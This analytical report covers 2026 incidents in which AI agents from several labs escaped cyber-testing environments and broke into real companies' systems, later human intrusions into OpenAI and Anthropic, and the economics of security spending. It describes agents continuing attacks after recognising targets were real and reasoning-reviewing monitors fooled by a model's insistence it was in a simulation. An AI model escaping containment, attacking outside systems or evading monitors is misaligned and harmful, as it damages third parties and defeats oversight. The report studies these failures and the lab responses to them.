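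Anthropic also withdrew part of its first explanation. In July it had described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, and had contrasted them with OpenAI's. After more analysis, it concluded that Claude had been reckless and tended to dismiss evidence that the systems it was attacking were real. Anthropic said the first analysis was limited because it wanted to disclose the incidents quickly. Publishing within a week may therefore mean that a company has to correct itself later, but it lets other developers start checking their own systems sooner.

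Developers kept searching for incidents into the autumn. OpenAI revealed that its agents had in May hacked RubyGems, which distributes software packages, according to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*. *Top AI companies probing tens of thousands of security incidents* (Mills, 2026) cited unnamed sources who said that OpenAI, Anthropic and outside researchers were examining tens of thousands of cases in which models had behaved in problematic ways. Some came from tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, and most had caused no known harm. The total partly reflects how hard the companies were looking, so it does not mean that security had suddenly worsened.

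### What Anthropic paused and what it kept

The first search took about a day and probably cost Anthropic little, but the measures that followed were more expensive. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which Anthropic published on 31 August, describes what the company had stopped, restarted and added by then.

| Measure | Position on 31 August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Stop to internal cyber evaluations | Over |
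| Stop to external cyber evaluations | Over, with new rules for the partners that run them |
| Pause of higher-risk reinforcement learning, which lasted several weeks | Mostly over, though some high-risk training tasks were still on hold |
| Classifier that blocks attempts to escape from a test, ends the test and alerts a person | In use |
| Stronger isolation for high-risk internal cyber tests | In use |
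| Monitoring of most other internal work by AI agents | In use, though it reviews the work afterwards |

The pauses had mostly ended within about six weeks, but the new controls remained. OpenAI's response followed the same pattern. Anthropic gave no figure for the delay or the staff time, so outsiders cannot compare the two companies on either measure.

Anthropic's stronger isolation of its environments is the best evidence that it was learning from OpenAI's failure as well as its own. Claude had reached the internet through an open connection, and closing that connection would have fixed the problem. OpenAI's agents, however, had broken out of a sealed environment through an unknown flaw. Anthropic said the breakout showed that it needed to strengthen the environments themselves, and it had unreleased models try to escape from them so that it could repair the weaknesses they found.

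Other measures were simple enough that Anthropic could have taken them earlier. Its new rules ask testing partners to block internet access by default, check the connection before every test and state which systems the model may attack. They also say that a model should first try to escape under close supervision, and that a monitor should watch each test as it runs. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a researcher at Georgetown University, thought such incidents were preventable and suggested similar checks in an NPR interview about OpenAI's break-in (carried by BTPM).

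When Anthropic tested the new monitoring on records of the original incidents, the monitors that block actions as they happen caught the behaviour reliably. However, some of the monitors that review a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed Mythos 5's attack, because the model's reasoning insisted that it was in a simulation and these monitors also treated that as true.

By late August, OpenAI's disclosure was no longer the only pressure on Anthropic. Anthropic had publicised incidents of its own, the UK AI Security Institute had reported on 4 August that Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet during a separate test, and Casar had written to the company on 10 August. The search and the stop on 23 July are therefore much clearer evidence of a peer effect than the later controls.

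OpenAI's response gave politicians a standard to hold Anthropic to. In his second letter, on 2 September, Casar pointed out that OpenAI had published a full technical report and held back its largest training run, and asked whether Anthropic would do the same. Anthropic later published a detailed assessment and signed an agreement giving METR wide access to records and employees for at least eight weeks. Anthropic had been discussing a review with METR since July, so the September letter cannot have been the original reason for the review.

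### The staff Anthropic had already moved

Before the break-in, Anthropic had already moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, its largest known commitment of staff. It disclosed the move in its post of 31 August. ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents* reported it as though it were one of the changes the company was making after the incidents.

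Anthropic says the effort began in early April. Its security team had concluded that the company's exposure was growing faster than its defences, partly because Mythos was capable enough to attract well-resourced attackers and partly because employees were using far more AI agents. Some researchers also moved from model training to security and safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its old work. Most had done so by early summer, so the transfer was largely over when OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face.

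Anthropic made a similar kind of move months before OpenAI's code red, too early for the break-in to have caused it. It did so without a publicised break-in, because its models had become more capable. OpenAI also attributed the code red to better models, so it might have moved many of the staff involved even without the break-in.

Anthropic's spring security effort did more to prevent theft than its response to the July incidents did. In the spring, the company reduced the number of accounts with permanent access to systems that hold model weights or customer data, and set its computing clusters to block outgoing traffic by default. The measures it added after July mainly protect outsiders from its models. But Anthropic had overlooked evaluations in the spring, especially those run by other companies, and corrected that only after OpenAI's disclosure.

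All these details about the spring come from Anthropic, which published them when it needed to show that it took security seriously. It did not say how many of the 150 engineers stayed in security work.

### Meta's and Google's disclosures

Meta and Google seem to have learned of their break-ins through the same chain of events. OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic's search, Anthropic alerted Irregular on 27 July, and Irregular says it notified all the relevant developers in late July. The publicity therefore probably exposed failures at two companies that had not announced any search of their own.

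Meta confirmed its incident on 5 August. Mann had learned from unnamed sources that Muse Spark 1.1 broke into a company and changed its internal systems (*A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing*). Meta promised a "full retrospective" once it had the facts (Osmonbekov, 2026, *Meta becomes third major AI lab after Anthropic and OpenAI*). NPR (2026) reported that Meta would not give further details of what the model had done, and that the company had unveiled a new programming tool, Muse Code, the same day.

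When Meta confirmed its own incident, it announced no new security staff, controls or pause. Reuters' *Meta AI model hacks another company during testing* (2026) reports that Meta attributed the open connection to Irregular, which said it was the "exact same" problem that Anthropic had already disclosed. In an August letter to Meta, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) rejected misconfiguration as an excuse and called for federal rules on testing and disclosure.

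Google waited longer to publicly disclose break-ins by its Gemini model, which had entered three companies' systems in May, once by guessing passwords and twice by using login details it found in public repositories. Google told the companies and federal authorities, but told the public only after The Wall Street Journal asked about the break-ins in September. According to Rediff's *Google Gemini hacked three companies in first known AI 'breakout'* (2026), Google did not think the event warranted disclosure because Gemini had done no damage and had stopped once it identified the systems as real.

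Google compared the event to a bug bounty, a scheme in which a company invites outsiders to test its systems and pays them to report flaws. The comparison is poor because the three companies had not invited Gemini. Their security also depended on Gemini recognising its mistake, and in Anthropic's tests Opus 4.7 had continued its attack after recognising that the target was real.

Google worked with Irregular to change the firm's testing process, Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, said in Reuters' *Gemini hacked 3 companies in first known autonomous breakout by Google's AI* (2026). Google described no other changes. Meta and Google may have done more in private, but the visible peer effect was much weaker at both than at Anthropic, even though all three had similar failures and heard about them at about the same time. Irregular's repairs could have made further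 changes seem unnecessary, since they fixed the shared fault for every customer at once.

### Zuckerberg's case against a general slowdown

On 15 September Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued that developers already had good reasons to make their models safe. According to Mint's *Zuckerberg's 'Safety' Jibe at Rivals OpenAI & Anthropic*, he said that a company that thought a model was unsafe should delay it without waiting for its rivals to agree, and that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary. He said Meta had delayed Muse for several months to work on safety and security.

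The delay to Muse's launch cannot be counted as a response to the Hugging Face break-in, though it may have been a substantial investment. Zuckerberg gave no dates for the delay and mentioned no incident in his post, which ETV Bharat's *AI భద్రత కోసమే 'Muse' లాంఛ్ వాయిదా* (2026) reproduced in full. He described the delay as "part of our day-to-day work".

He said developers would act on their own because customers will not want agents that fail to do what they ask, and because developers face significant liability if their models cause harm. The first reason offers outsiders little protection. An agent that breaks into another company to finish its task may be doing what its user asked, so the user has less reason to object than the victim.

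Liability would protect outsiders better if courts enforced it. Ciaran Martin, former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told Gallagher and colleagues that an ordinary cybersecurity company could face lawsuits and possibly regulatory action over similar mistakes. By early August a group of Republican state attorneys general had asked OpenAI to preserve documents about its break-in, but such a request is far less serious than a penalty large enough to change a developer's budget.

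Anthropic disagreed with Zuckerberg about what companies can do alone. It said a developer could put safety before speed in its own decisions, but that companies and governments had to coordinate to prevent a race towards lower standards. In February it had dropped its pause pledge, partly because of competition.

### Pressure to keep moving

Will DePue, a researcher who left OpenAI in April 2026, wrote on X that AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security" and that moving fast mattered more to them than protection even from the country's greatest adversaries. NDTV carried his remarks in the Reuters report on OpenAI's internal warnings. Some OpenAI employees who had raised security concerns also concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security.

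In response to the employees' concerns, OpenAI spokesperson Elana Widmann said that OpenAI was one of the most targeted organisations in the world and that its recent actions showed its security programme "identifying risks and responding decisively". Her answer does not address whether competition had caused OpenAI to accept weaker security, and recent actions are poor evidence about its security in earlier years.

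DePue's claim fits the account of executives telling worried employees that OpenAI's tests had to move quickly to meet release dates. But he left before the break-in, and the claim is too strong as a general rule. Anthropic stopped most new product features in the spring, and both companies paused some training in the summer, so they were willing to lose some time, at least for a few weeks.

Those summer pauses may have been easier to accept because they came close together, between late July and the end of August. A company falls less far behind if its closest rival has also paused. There is no evidence that the two companies coordinated, and Meta launched a competing programming tool in the same period.

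### Whether the market rewards security

Competition could also increase spending on security if customers left developers that had break-ins. Patrick Moorhead, chief analyst at Moor Insights and Strategy, told Osmonbekov that security was "moving up" among the criteria companies use to choose technology partners. He expected the loss of trust to hurt the developers' business, but he named no customer that had switched and gave no figures.

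Some developers act as though businesses will pay for security. Anthropic announced Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, its combination of misuse monitoring and zero data retention, the same week it described its response to the incidents. Zuckerberg said trust would increasingly distinguish one developer's models from another's. At an event that month, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said market pressure would hold companies accountable, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). Both men run companies that would benefit if governments left the matter to the market, and neither cited a developer that had lost sales after a break-in.

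Customers also have trouble rewarding good security because they cannot observe it. Google's break-ins stayed out of the news for almost two months after the company learned of them, so a business choosing between Gemini and Claude in August would have known about Claude's failures and not Gemini's. Anthropic would have looked like the riskier choice because it had searched its records and published what it found.

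There is less evidence about government contracts. Reuters reported that in early August the White House invited Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to discuss a new framework for testing the cybersecurity risks of advanced models. The framework was voluntary and would not cover models whose weights are public. Good results might eventually help a developer win government work, but the reported plan did not make them a condition of any contract.

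Pressure from investors could lead developers to do more security work or less. OpenAI and Anthropic were both planning very large stock-market listings, and extra security work could slow their research and complicate those plans, according to NDTV. But a serious break-in shortly before a listing could put off buyers of the shares. Both companies accepted some delay despite their listing plans, as OpenAI's pauses and Anthropic's spring transfer show, but neither has linked those decisions to investors.

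## Intrusions and an alleged insider in autumn 2026

After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI and Anthropic worked mainly on isolating and monitoring their own models, though OpenAI's code red also covered much of its ordinary software. Thieves and spies could still get in by other routes. Between mid-September and late October 2026, the public learned that outside researchers had entered internal systems at both companies, and that an OpenAI engineer had allegedly hidden a recorder in a conference room. Neither company has reported losing model weights in these cases. The exposed or threatened information was mostly code, staff messages and conversations, which are harder to restrict because employees use them all day.

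### The recorder in OpenAI's conference room

On 30 September OpenAI found an audio recorder behind a television in a conference room at its San Francisco offices. According to UA.News' *US court keeps former OpenAI engineer Alfozan in custody*, which summarises a Fortune report, executives and sometimes government officials discussed sensitive matters in the room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a 35-year-old Saudi citizen who worked as an engineer at OpenAI. The case became public on 13 October, when he appeared in court on a charge of intercepting, or trying to intercept, spoken communications. He is presumed innocent and had not entered a plea when a judge considered bail later that month.

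Investigators say the employee installed the listening device on 28 September. The conference room had no camera at the time, but cameras elsewhere had shown him near the room about half a dozen times that month. He had no authority to use the room. OpenAI then put a camera in it, and the FBI says the camera filmed him checking behind the television (ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026)).

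Prosecutors also allege that he used an AI tool meant for OpenAI's staff to look up executives' visits to Saudi Arabia and find out which executives were likely to meet Saudi ministers. They say he often exchanged messages with a member of the Saudi royal family, who wanted him to join an AI startup there, Reuters reported in an article carried by NDTV. His phone held photographs of television panels in other OpenAI premises, which prosecutors regard as possible preparation for more devices.

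Prosecutors have not charged Alfozan with spying. They told the court that he may have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both, and that more serious charges might follow, according to Khaleej Times' *US judge orders engineer held without bail in OpenAI recording device case* (2026). The current charge carries up to five years in prison. On 19 October the judge refused bail because he saw a significant risk that Alfozan would not return to court. Prosecutors pointed to his one-way ticket to Riyadh for 12 October. His lawyers replied that he was seeking US citizenship and had a citizenship interview on 6 November. The court scheduled its next hearing for the same day.

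OpenAI said it had no indications "at this time" that the accused employee had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. Quinn's *Saudi OpenAI employee charged with bugging ChatGPT owner's headquarters* reproduces the statement, which does not mention conversations, though these are what a recorder collects. A recorded conversation could reveal a valuable technique even if no files were taken.

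It is hard to tell whether the summer's investment helped OpenAI find the device. The company found it within about two days and said its AI models had helped identify who planted it. But OpenAI had already listed "insider-risk programs" among its defences in December 2025, ITPro reported. Anthropic and Google also had controls on their staff. Anthropic had required a second person's approval for access to weights since May 2025, and Google was comparing employees' logins with their badge scans when Linwei Ding copied its documents. All these measures predate the arrest, so it cannot have prompted them. The camera is the only new protection described in the court papers, and OpenAI installed it before the case became public.

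OpenAI reported the discovery to the FBI within nine days, whereas it had told neither the FBI nor the public about the 2023 intrusion. That suggests a greater willingness to involve the authorities, though reporting was also easier this time because OpenAI had a physical device and a suspect on its own staff.

### Hacktron's access to OpenAI's code

The security firm Hacktron AI entered OpenAI's systems on 25 July 2026, but the public learned of it only on 18 September, when the researchers described it on X. Tom's Hardware's *Hackers breach OpenAI using Claude tools* gives both dates, and Deutscher (2026) covered the announcement the same day in *Cybersecurity researchers gain access to OpenAI’s GitHub repository using Claude*. OpenAI therefore had almost eight weeks to respond before publication.

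Three Hacktron researchers, working under OpenAI's bug bounty programme and with help from Anthropic's Claude, got into several employees' ChatGPT accounts and from there into OpenAI's main code repository. The intrusion started at the company's public discussion forum and took less than 72 hours, according to *Monorepos make coding agents more useful* (Plumb, 2026). The researchers submitted one harmless change as proof, which OpenAI never approved, and stopped without reading the source code. They wrote that they could in theory also have reached employees' Slack messages and emails.

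The repository reportedly held much of OpenAI's technical know-how but no model weights (Digital Trends' *Security researchers used Claude to hack into OpenAI*). OpenAI told Reuters that it keeps much of its most sensitive work in separate repositories with strict access controls.

The intrusion came five days after OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to its own tests, and probably before the code red. It therefore reflects OpenAI's security before most of the summer's investment, and is not evidence that the investment failed.

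The case is better evidence of how far OpenAI kept an older promise. In September 2024 the company said it was expanding its limits on employees' access to information. Nearly two years later, an employee's account still gave access to a repository that, according to Reuters' sources, held most of the company's code. Some code was in separate repositories, which suggests that OpenAI had partly kept the promise. Going further would have made daily work harder because, as Plumb explains, a single repository makes it easier to work across projects.

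Keeping so much code together has also become riskier, and would have even if OpenAI had left the arrangement unchanged since 2022. Reuters' sources said the repository was so dense and complicated that it may once have deterred attackers, but AI agents can now search that much material.

OpenAI reportedly fixed its part of the problem within 14 hours of Hacktron's report, so publicity cannot explain the repair. Frenkel and colleagues reported that Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's chief information security officer, told the researchers it was "pretty sad" that they had gone to such lengths. He later apologised, and OpenAI paid them $6,500.

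A September report from the Objective-See Foundation, a nonprofit that studies security and privacy, made slower progress. The foundation had found a flaw that could reveal a user's entire ChatGPT history to someone who had already compromised the user's device. Patrick Wardle of the foundation told the Times that the report languished in OpenAI's official programme until he contacted Stuckey and friends at the company, who were responsive. OpenAI then fixed the flaw and paid the foundation $500.

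This happened after the code red, which suggests that the extra effort had not yet improved how OpenAI handled outside warnings, though one delayed report does not prove a general problem. In early November the company announced much larger rewards for such reports. The criticism in the Times may have contributed, as Wardle had complained that $500 was low for so serious a flaw. Higher rewards will probably bring in more reports, and OpenAI will need more staff to read them promptly.

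### Cathedral's access to Anthropic's business systems

Cathedral Systems is a start-up that sells cybersecurity services to the US government. Former members of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting body in the Trump administration, founded it earlier in 2026. It tested Anthropic's security under Anthropic's bug bounty programme. TechRadar's *AI startup claims it hacked Anthropic in 12 hours* reports that its researchers spent several days failing to break in, then used AI agents, which found a way in through other companies' business software in less than 12 hours.

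Cathedral reported its findings to Anthropic in early October, according to Inc. Russia's summary of The Washington Post's article. The Post published the article on 26 October, according to 24 Chasa's *Стартъп на бивши служители на Мъск проби защитата на Anthropic*.

The two companies broadly agree on what happened. Cathedral says its agents reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and Slack messages in which employees discussed Anthropic's most advanced models. Anthropic confirmed that the agents had accessed a "limited set" of sales, personnel and IT systems, which held contact details and basic account records for some customers and partners. It said Cathedral had not reached source code, model weights or customers' conversations with Claude.

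Anthropic says Cathedral exaggerated the danger to national security and broke the programme's rules by failing to disclose everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral says it kept its access to data to a minimum, in line with industry practice. Without the records of what the agents opened, outsiders cannot settle how serious the intrusion was or whether Cathedral followed the rules.

Both companies also had commercial reasons for their positions. Cathedral could use a dramatic intrusion to advertise its services, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. An unnamed senior official in the Trump administration sided with Cathedral, saying that if a new company could do this, the Chinese were "potentially" not far behind. The administration is not neutral either, because it employs Cathedral and has had a long dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude. Alex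 Stamos, a security executive who examined the findings, called them serious and thought Anthropic could have managed its outside software better. His opinion deserves more weight because he criticised a specific practice that is common across the industry.

Anthropic said its monitoring had detected some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that it cut off access the same day. It switched off the affected services until their suppliers confirmed they had closed the gaps, and it found no sign that anyone else had used those gaps. Anthropic took these steps in response to the intrusion itself, before the incident was publicised.

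The failed direct attempts fit with Anthropic's claim to have strengthened its own systems in the spring. They are only weak evidence that this work succeeded, because Cathedral took an easier route. A spy who reached the same Slack messages might have used them to plan how to reach the weights.

The spring work had evidently left Anthropic exposed through its suppliers. Anthropic cannot repair another company's program, but its engineers can decide what information to put in it and which internal systems it may reach. Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs therefore overstated the problem when he told TechRadar that a company is only as secure as its weakest supplier and that "no amount of in-house engineering changes that".

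Slack is an obvious candidate for tighter restrictions. RBC-Ukraine's *Пробили защиту за 12 часов* reported that an Anthropic developer had resigned publicly in September, saying the company took unjustified risks by discussing critical work in ordinary messaging software. Mohan Pedhapati of Hacktron made the same objection to OpenAI, whose 2023 intruder had also read staff messages. Restricting such discussions would make it harder for colleagues to help one another. Reuters reported that both companies have tried to keep a relatively open research culture because it attracts staff and leads to new ideas. They may therefore be slower to restrict messages than model weights, which few employees need to handle directly.

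### Staff warnings since before ChatGPT

On 3 November 2026 Reuters reported, citing five people familiar with the matter, that OpenAI employees had raised security concerns before the company launched ChatGPT in late 2022. They argued to senior leaders and the board that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information about OpenAI's technology with relative ease.

They complained that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see technical details of projects unrelated to their own work, and that much of the research documentation was on GitHub and Slack. Three of them added that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including the sandboxes, or isolated environments, in which researchers test new models. Employees often modified these tools without anyone checking whether the changes had created weaknesses.

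The complaint about sandboxes looks important because OpenAI's agents escaped from one in July. A company that rarely checks its sandboxes is less likely to find flaws before its models do, though Reuters did not report that a regular review would have found the flaw these agents used.

OpenAI replied that it has a strong approach to security under Stuckey and now reviews its internal tools regularly. It also said it had restricted access to sensitive work, which one of Reuters' sources confirmed. OpenAI has therefore done some of what employees had asked for. Reuters gave no dates for these changes, so OpenAI may have made them slowly in response to the private warnings, or only after the break-in.

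Other evidence suggests that private warnings had limited effect. The Times reported that executives went ahead with model tests despite employees' concerns about monitoring. Employees also asked about weaknesses in the software that OpenAI used to manage day-to-day safety, and said that managers dismissed the questions or acted on them too slowly. OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said the company takes all security concerns seriously, but acknowledged "a need to move faster".

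These accounts come mostly from dissatisfied people. An employee whose warning led to a quick repair has little reason to call a reporter, so such successes are probably missing from the public record. Hacktron's case is an exception because the researchers published it themselves.

The difference between Hacktron's 14 hours and the employees' years is probably due more to the kind of warning than to publicity. Hacktron demonstrated a particular flaw that a few engineers could fix. The employees wanted OpenAI to change how it stored code, shared research and scheduled tests, which would have slowed many teams to prevent a theft that might never happen. A visible failure can make those delays easier to justify to managers.

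Anthropic's case shows that a failure is not always necessary to prompt investment in security. The company transferred engineers in the spring after a private warning, but that warning came from the people responsible for security, at a time when a more capable model was making the danger easier to see.

### The next security sprint

OpenAI announced its "next internal security sprint", with Cathedral as its partner, on 2 November, after Reuters had asked for comment and a day before Reuters published its article. Outside researchers and OpenAI staff would use its models to look for weaknesses.

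OpenAI's choice of Cathedral as a partner suggests that the coming article wasn't the only influence on its decision. A week earlier, the Post had reported that Cathedral had got into Anthropic's systems. OpenAI may have hired the firm partly to avoid the same embarrassment, which would be a peer effect. But OpenAI and Cathedral could equally have been in talks for some time, and OpenAI presented the sprint as a continuation of its earlier work.

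OpenAI has published some results from the first sprint, the code red, which covered more than 100 service areas. According to OpenAI's *The defender’s window is closing*, 37% of the findings were duplicates, and testers could reproduce 19.5% of the findings in a running system. Staff also found that some fixes they had approved were not yet in place everywhere, so OpenAI had closed fewer weaknesses than it had written fixes for. It then checked more of its fixes after installing them.

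Such a sprint can find flaws in software, perhaps including the kind Hacktron used. It is much less likely to find a recorder behind a television, or to stop an employee from reading material they are authorised to see. Cathedral's experience with suppliers' software could make the second sprint broader than the first.

OpenAI has so far only promised the sprint, and had not announced a start date by 3 November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Details Security Sprint as Reuters Reports Earlier Staff Warnings* (2026). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on 18 November, describes the company's changes since July and focuses on containing and monitoring its own models.

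## Why a developer may wait for a visible failure

OpenAI's managers were slow to act on employees' warnings about security. Economists who study security have explained why even a competent company might delay. Some delays save the company money without harming anyone else, while others benefit the company only because other people would bear most of the damage.

### How much protection is worth buying

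In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) asked how much a company should spend to protect a set of information. They compared the cost of extra security with the expected loss it prevents, which is the size of the loss multiplied by the fall in its probability. The company should keep spending until one more dollar of security prevents only one dollar of expected loss.

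In the simplest version of the model, an attack is certain to come. L is the loss from a breach, and v is the probability that the attack succeeds if the company spends nothing extra. Spending z lowers that probability to S(z, v), so the net benefit is (v − S(z, v)) × L − z. Gordon and Loeb assume that each extra dollar reduces the probability by less than the one before, and that no amount of money removes the risk entirely.

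A hypothetical developer would lose $2 billion if someone stole its model weights, and its managers put the chance of theft, v, at 2%. Spending $z million on security cuts that chance from v to v/(1 + z/10), so the first $10 million halves it and the next $20 million halves it again.

If the developer spends nothing, its expected loss is 2% of 2,000, or 40. If it spends 10, the expected loss falls to 20 and its total cost is 30. If it spends 30, the expected loss falls to 10, but the total cost rises to 40. The total cost is lowest when it spends 10. For any starting probability v and loss L large enough to justify spending, the best amount under this formula is 10 × (√(vL/10) − 1).

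Suppose an incident at a rival then becomes public, and the managers realise that the chance of theft was 8% all along. Their expected loss without extra security is 160, and the best level of spending rises to 30, for a total cost of 70, compared with 90 if they kept spending 10. The developer triples its spending because its managers now have a better estimate of the risk, although the attackers are no more dangerous than before.

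Managers may need an incident to correct their estimate of security's benefits, because those benefits are hard to see. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues (2015), in *Reducing the Challenges to Making Cybersecurity Investments in the Private Sector*, point out that nobody can observe the cost of a breach that never happened. A new product, by contrast, brings in revenue that managers can count and investors reward.

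An incident could also lead managers to give up on protection, by convincing them that theft is almost inevitable. Gordon and Loeb studied a kind of defence that becomes extremely expensive when information is very exposed. In one of their examples, with a potential loss of $400,000, security was worth buying only if the chance of a breach was between about 10% and 70%. Meta's open release of Llama 2 after the LLaMA leak looks a little like such a decision, though Meta had favoured sharing its models before the leak.

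### The 37% limit

Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that, for the two families of formulas they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% of its expected loss on extra security. The exact limit is 1/e, where e is about 2.718. The invented developer spends 10 against an expected loss of 40, or 25%, which is the highest share possible under its formula.

The limit applies to the expected loss, not the value of the information. A developer with a 2% chance of losing 2,000 has an expected loss of 40 and should spend less than 15, even though the weights are worth far more.

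*Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016), a review of the model, credits the mathematicians Lelarge and Baryshnikov with extending the limit to many other formulas. The limit holds for any log-convex formula, meaning one in which each extra dollar cuts the remaining probability by the same percentage as the dollar before it, or by a smaller one.

To prove this, let z be the best amount for the company to spend, and let g be the proportional rate at which spending cuts the remaining probability at that point. Another dollar then prevents exactly one dollar of expected loss, so g × S × L = 1. Earlier dollars cut the probability at a proportional rate of at least g, so S is at most v × e^(−gz). Combining the two gives z ≤ vL × gz × e^(−gz). Since gz × e^(−gz) is never more than 1/e, z is at most vL/e.

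The limit can fail if later dollars do proportionally more than earlier ones. In *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, Willemson started from defences that remove a threat completely once the company has spent enough. He then adjusted them to satisfy all of Gordon and Loeb's assumptions and found that the best level of spending could approach 50% of the expected loss. When he dropped one condition about the smoothness of the formula, it could approach 100%.

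Protecting model weights may be one of these exceptions. Strong protection against one category of attack leaves the others open, so early spending might achieve little until the company has closed most of the routes to its weights. Gordon and Loeb also assume that a company faces no new fixed costs, such as having to replace equipment across a data centre before a control works. A developer that cited the 37% limit as a reason to stop spending would have to show that its defences met these conditions.

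### Harm that falls on other people

The calculation so far includes only the developer's own losses. A thief could use the stolen model to attack hospitals or banks, and the developer might never pay for the damage. Economists call this kind of harm an external cost.

Suppose a theft would cause total harm of 50,000, of which the developer would still bear 2,000. Even at the original 2% chance of theft, the expected total harm is 1,000, and the best spending is 90.

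| Chance of theft without extra spending | Loss counted | Best spending | Chance of theft after spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2,000 (the developer's own) | 10 | 1% |
| 8% | 2,000 (the developer's own) | 30 | 2% |
| 2% | 50,000 (everyone's) | 90 | 0.2% |
| 8% | 50,000 (everyone's) | 190 | 0.4% |

The incident makes the developer raise its spending from 10 to 30. If the chance of theft really is 8%, the best spending for society is 190, so the developer still spends 160 too little, even though an outsider might reasonably call the increase a strong response. The shortfall remains because publicity has corrected the developer's estimate of the risk without making it pay for any more of the harm.

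Because of the external cost, an overreaction by the developer can also benefit everyone else. If the true chance was 2% after all, raising spending from 10 to 30 increases the developer's own expected costs from 30 to 40 but reduces the expected cost to society, including the security spending, from 510 to 280. Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues note that when a company spends more than is best for itself, its spending may be closer to the right amount for society.

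Nobody knows the real figures for a frontier model. The gap would be much smaller if a stolen model did little harm to outsiders, but if the harm could be catastrophic, even 190 may be too low. Gordon and Loeb excluded catastrophic losses from their model because people will usually pay more than the expected loss to avoid a disaster.

### The case for waiting

In the examples above, a company makes a single decision about security, but it can also wait and decide later. In 2003 Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn argued that waiting can be worth money when managers are unsure how much an attack would cost them and cannot recover what they spend on a defence. Economists call the chance to postpone such a decision a real option.

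In a simple example, a company operates for two periods. A defence costs 30 and stops all further losses. The company has a 20% chance of being a target, and a target without the defence loses 50 in each period. The managers do not know whether their company is a target until they see a loss.

- Building the defence now costs 30.
- Never building it costs 20 on average, because there is a 20% chance of losing 100.
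- Waiting costs 16 on average. There is a 20% chance of losing 50 in the first period and then paying 30 for the defence.

Waiting is the cheapest choice because four companies in five never need the defence. The managers of the fifth made the best decision they could with what they knew, but an outsider who looked only at that company would think they had ignored a risk until it hurt them.

Böhme and Moore (2010) reached a similar conclusion for a company that faces many kinds of attack and does not know which is easiest. Attackers know the easiest method and use it. After each attack, the company can block that method, and the attackers move to the next. This happened to British banks when shops began to check PINs instead of signatures for card payments. Fraud in shops fell, but criminals took copied cards to foreign cash machines or used card details for purchases that didn't require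 the physical card.

Böhme and Moore calculated the best strategy for a company facing 25 possible threats. In one version the company had to choose all its defences at the start, and in the other it could add more after seeing attacks.

| Uncertainty about which attacks are easiest | Defences if the company chooses once | Initial defences if it can add more | Rounds with an attack if it chooses once | Rounds with an attack if it can add more |
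|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 11 | 11 | 0% | 0% |
| Moderate | 12 | 9 | 2.4% | 6.1% |
| High | 0 | 7 | 100% | 15.7% |
| Very high | 0 | 3 | 100% | 32.7% |

With moderate uncertainty, the company that could wait suffered more attacks but wasted less on defences it did not need. Its return on security spending rose from 31.2% to 52.8%. With high uncertainty, a company that had to choose all its defences in advance did best to buy none, so being able to respond later increased initial spending.

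Developers generally wait for a visible failure when dealing with misuse and distillation. Each attempt usually does limited damage, so a developer can wait to see which methods fraudsters prefer, as Anthropic did before it tightened its identity checks.

### When waiting costs too much

Böhme and Moore assumed that each attack cost $25,000 on an asset worth $1 million, so the company could afford to learn from several attacks. An AI developer cannot learn from the theft of its weights at such a small loss, because a single theft is irreversible and may give the thief all the weights.

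In the two-period example, suppose the first loss is 500 and irreversible. The defence still costs 30 to build now. Waiting costs 100 on average, because there is a 20% chance of losing 500 and nothing worth protecting remains after that loss, so building now is clearly better.

That conclusion depends on who bears the loss of 500. A developer keeps its own copy of a stolen model and will probably replace it with a better one within a year or so. If only 100 of the loss falls on the developer, waiting costs it 20 on average, less than the 30 for the defence, so it would do better to wait even though the expected cost to society is 100. With these numbers, the developer builds the defence in advance only if its share of the loss is more than 150.

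Waiting also depends on the company noticing the first loss. If it never discovers that it has lost 50, it does not build the defence and loses 50 again. Waiting then costs 20 on average, the same as never building. A developer that waits for evidence of state espionage may therefore not act until long after the theft. Managers may also take the lack of known attacks as a sign of safety and spend even less.

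A developer that waits to invest in security can sometimes learn from other companies' losses instead of its own. In Gordon, Loeb and Lucyshyn's original example, a company can hire security consultants for $1 million. They would save it either $40,000 or $200,000 a month, with equal probability, and the company will learn which after one month. Hiring them immediately for the year has an expected gain of $440,000. Waiting a month and hiring them only if the savings are high has an expected gain of $600,000, so the option to wait is worth $160,000.

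Gordon, Loeb, Lucyshyn and colleagues then let the company exchange information with similar firms, which allowed it to predict the savings correctly 85% of the time. Its best plan was to hire the consultants at once if it predicted high savings and otherwise wait, for an expected gain of $646,000. The chance that it would hire them at some point rose from 50% to 57.5%. If its predictions were right less than about 72% of the time, waiting was still better, even when it predicted high savings.

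A publicised incident at one developer can give the others this kind of information. OpenAI's disclosure in July 2026 was a very good guide to what Anthropic might find in its own records, because both companies ran similar tests. Rivals would learn much less from a break-in through an unusual weakness at one company, and would have more reason to keep waiting.

### Why liability reaches only part of the harm

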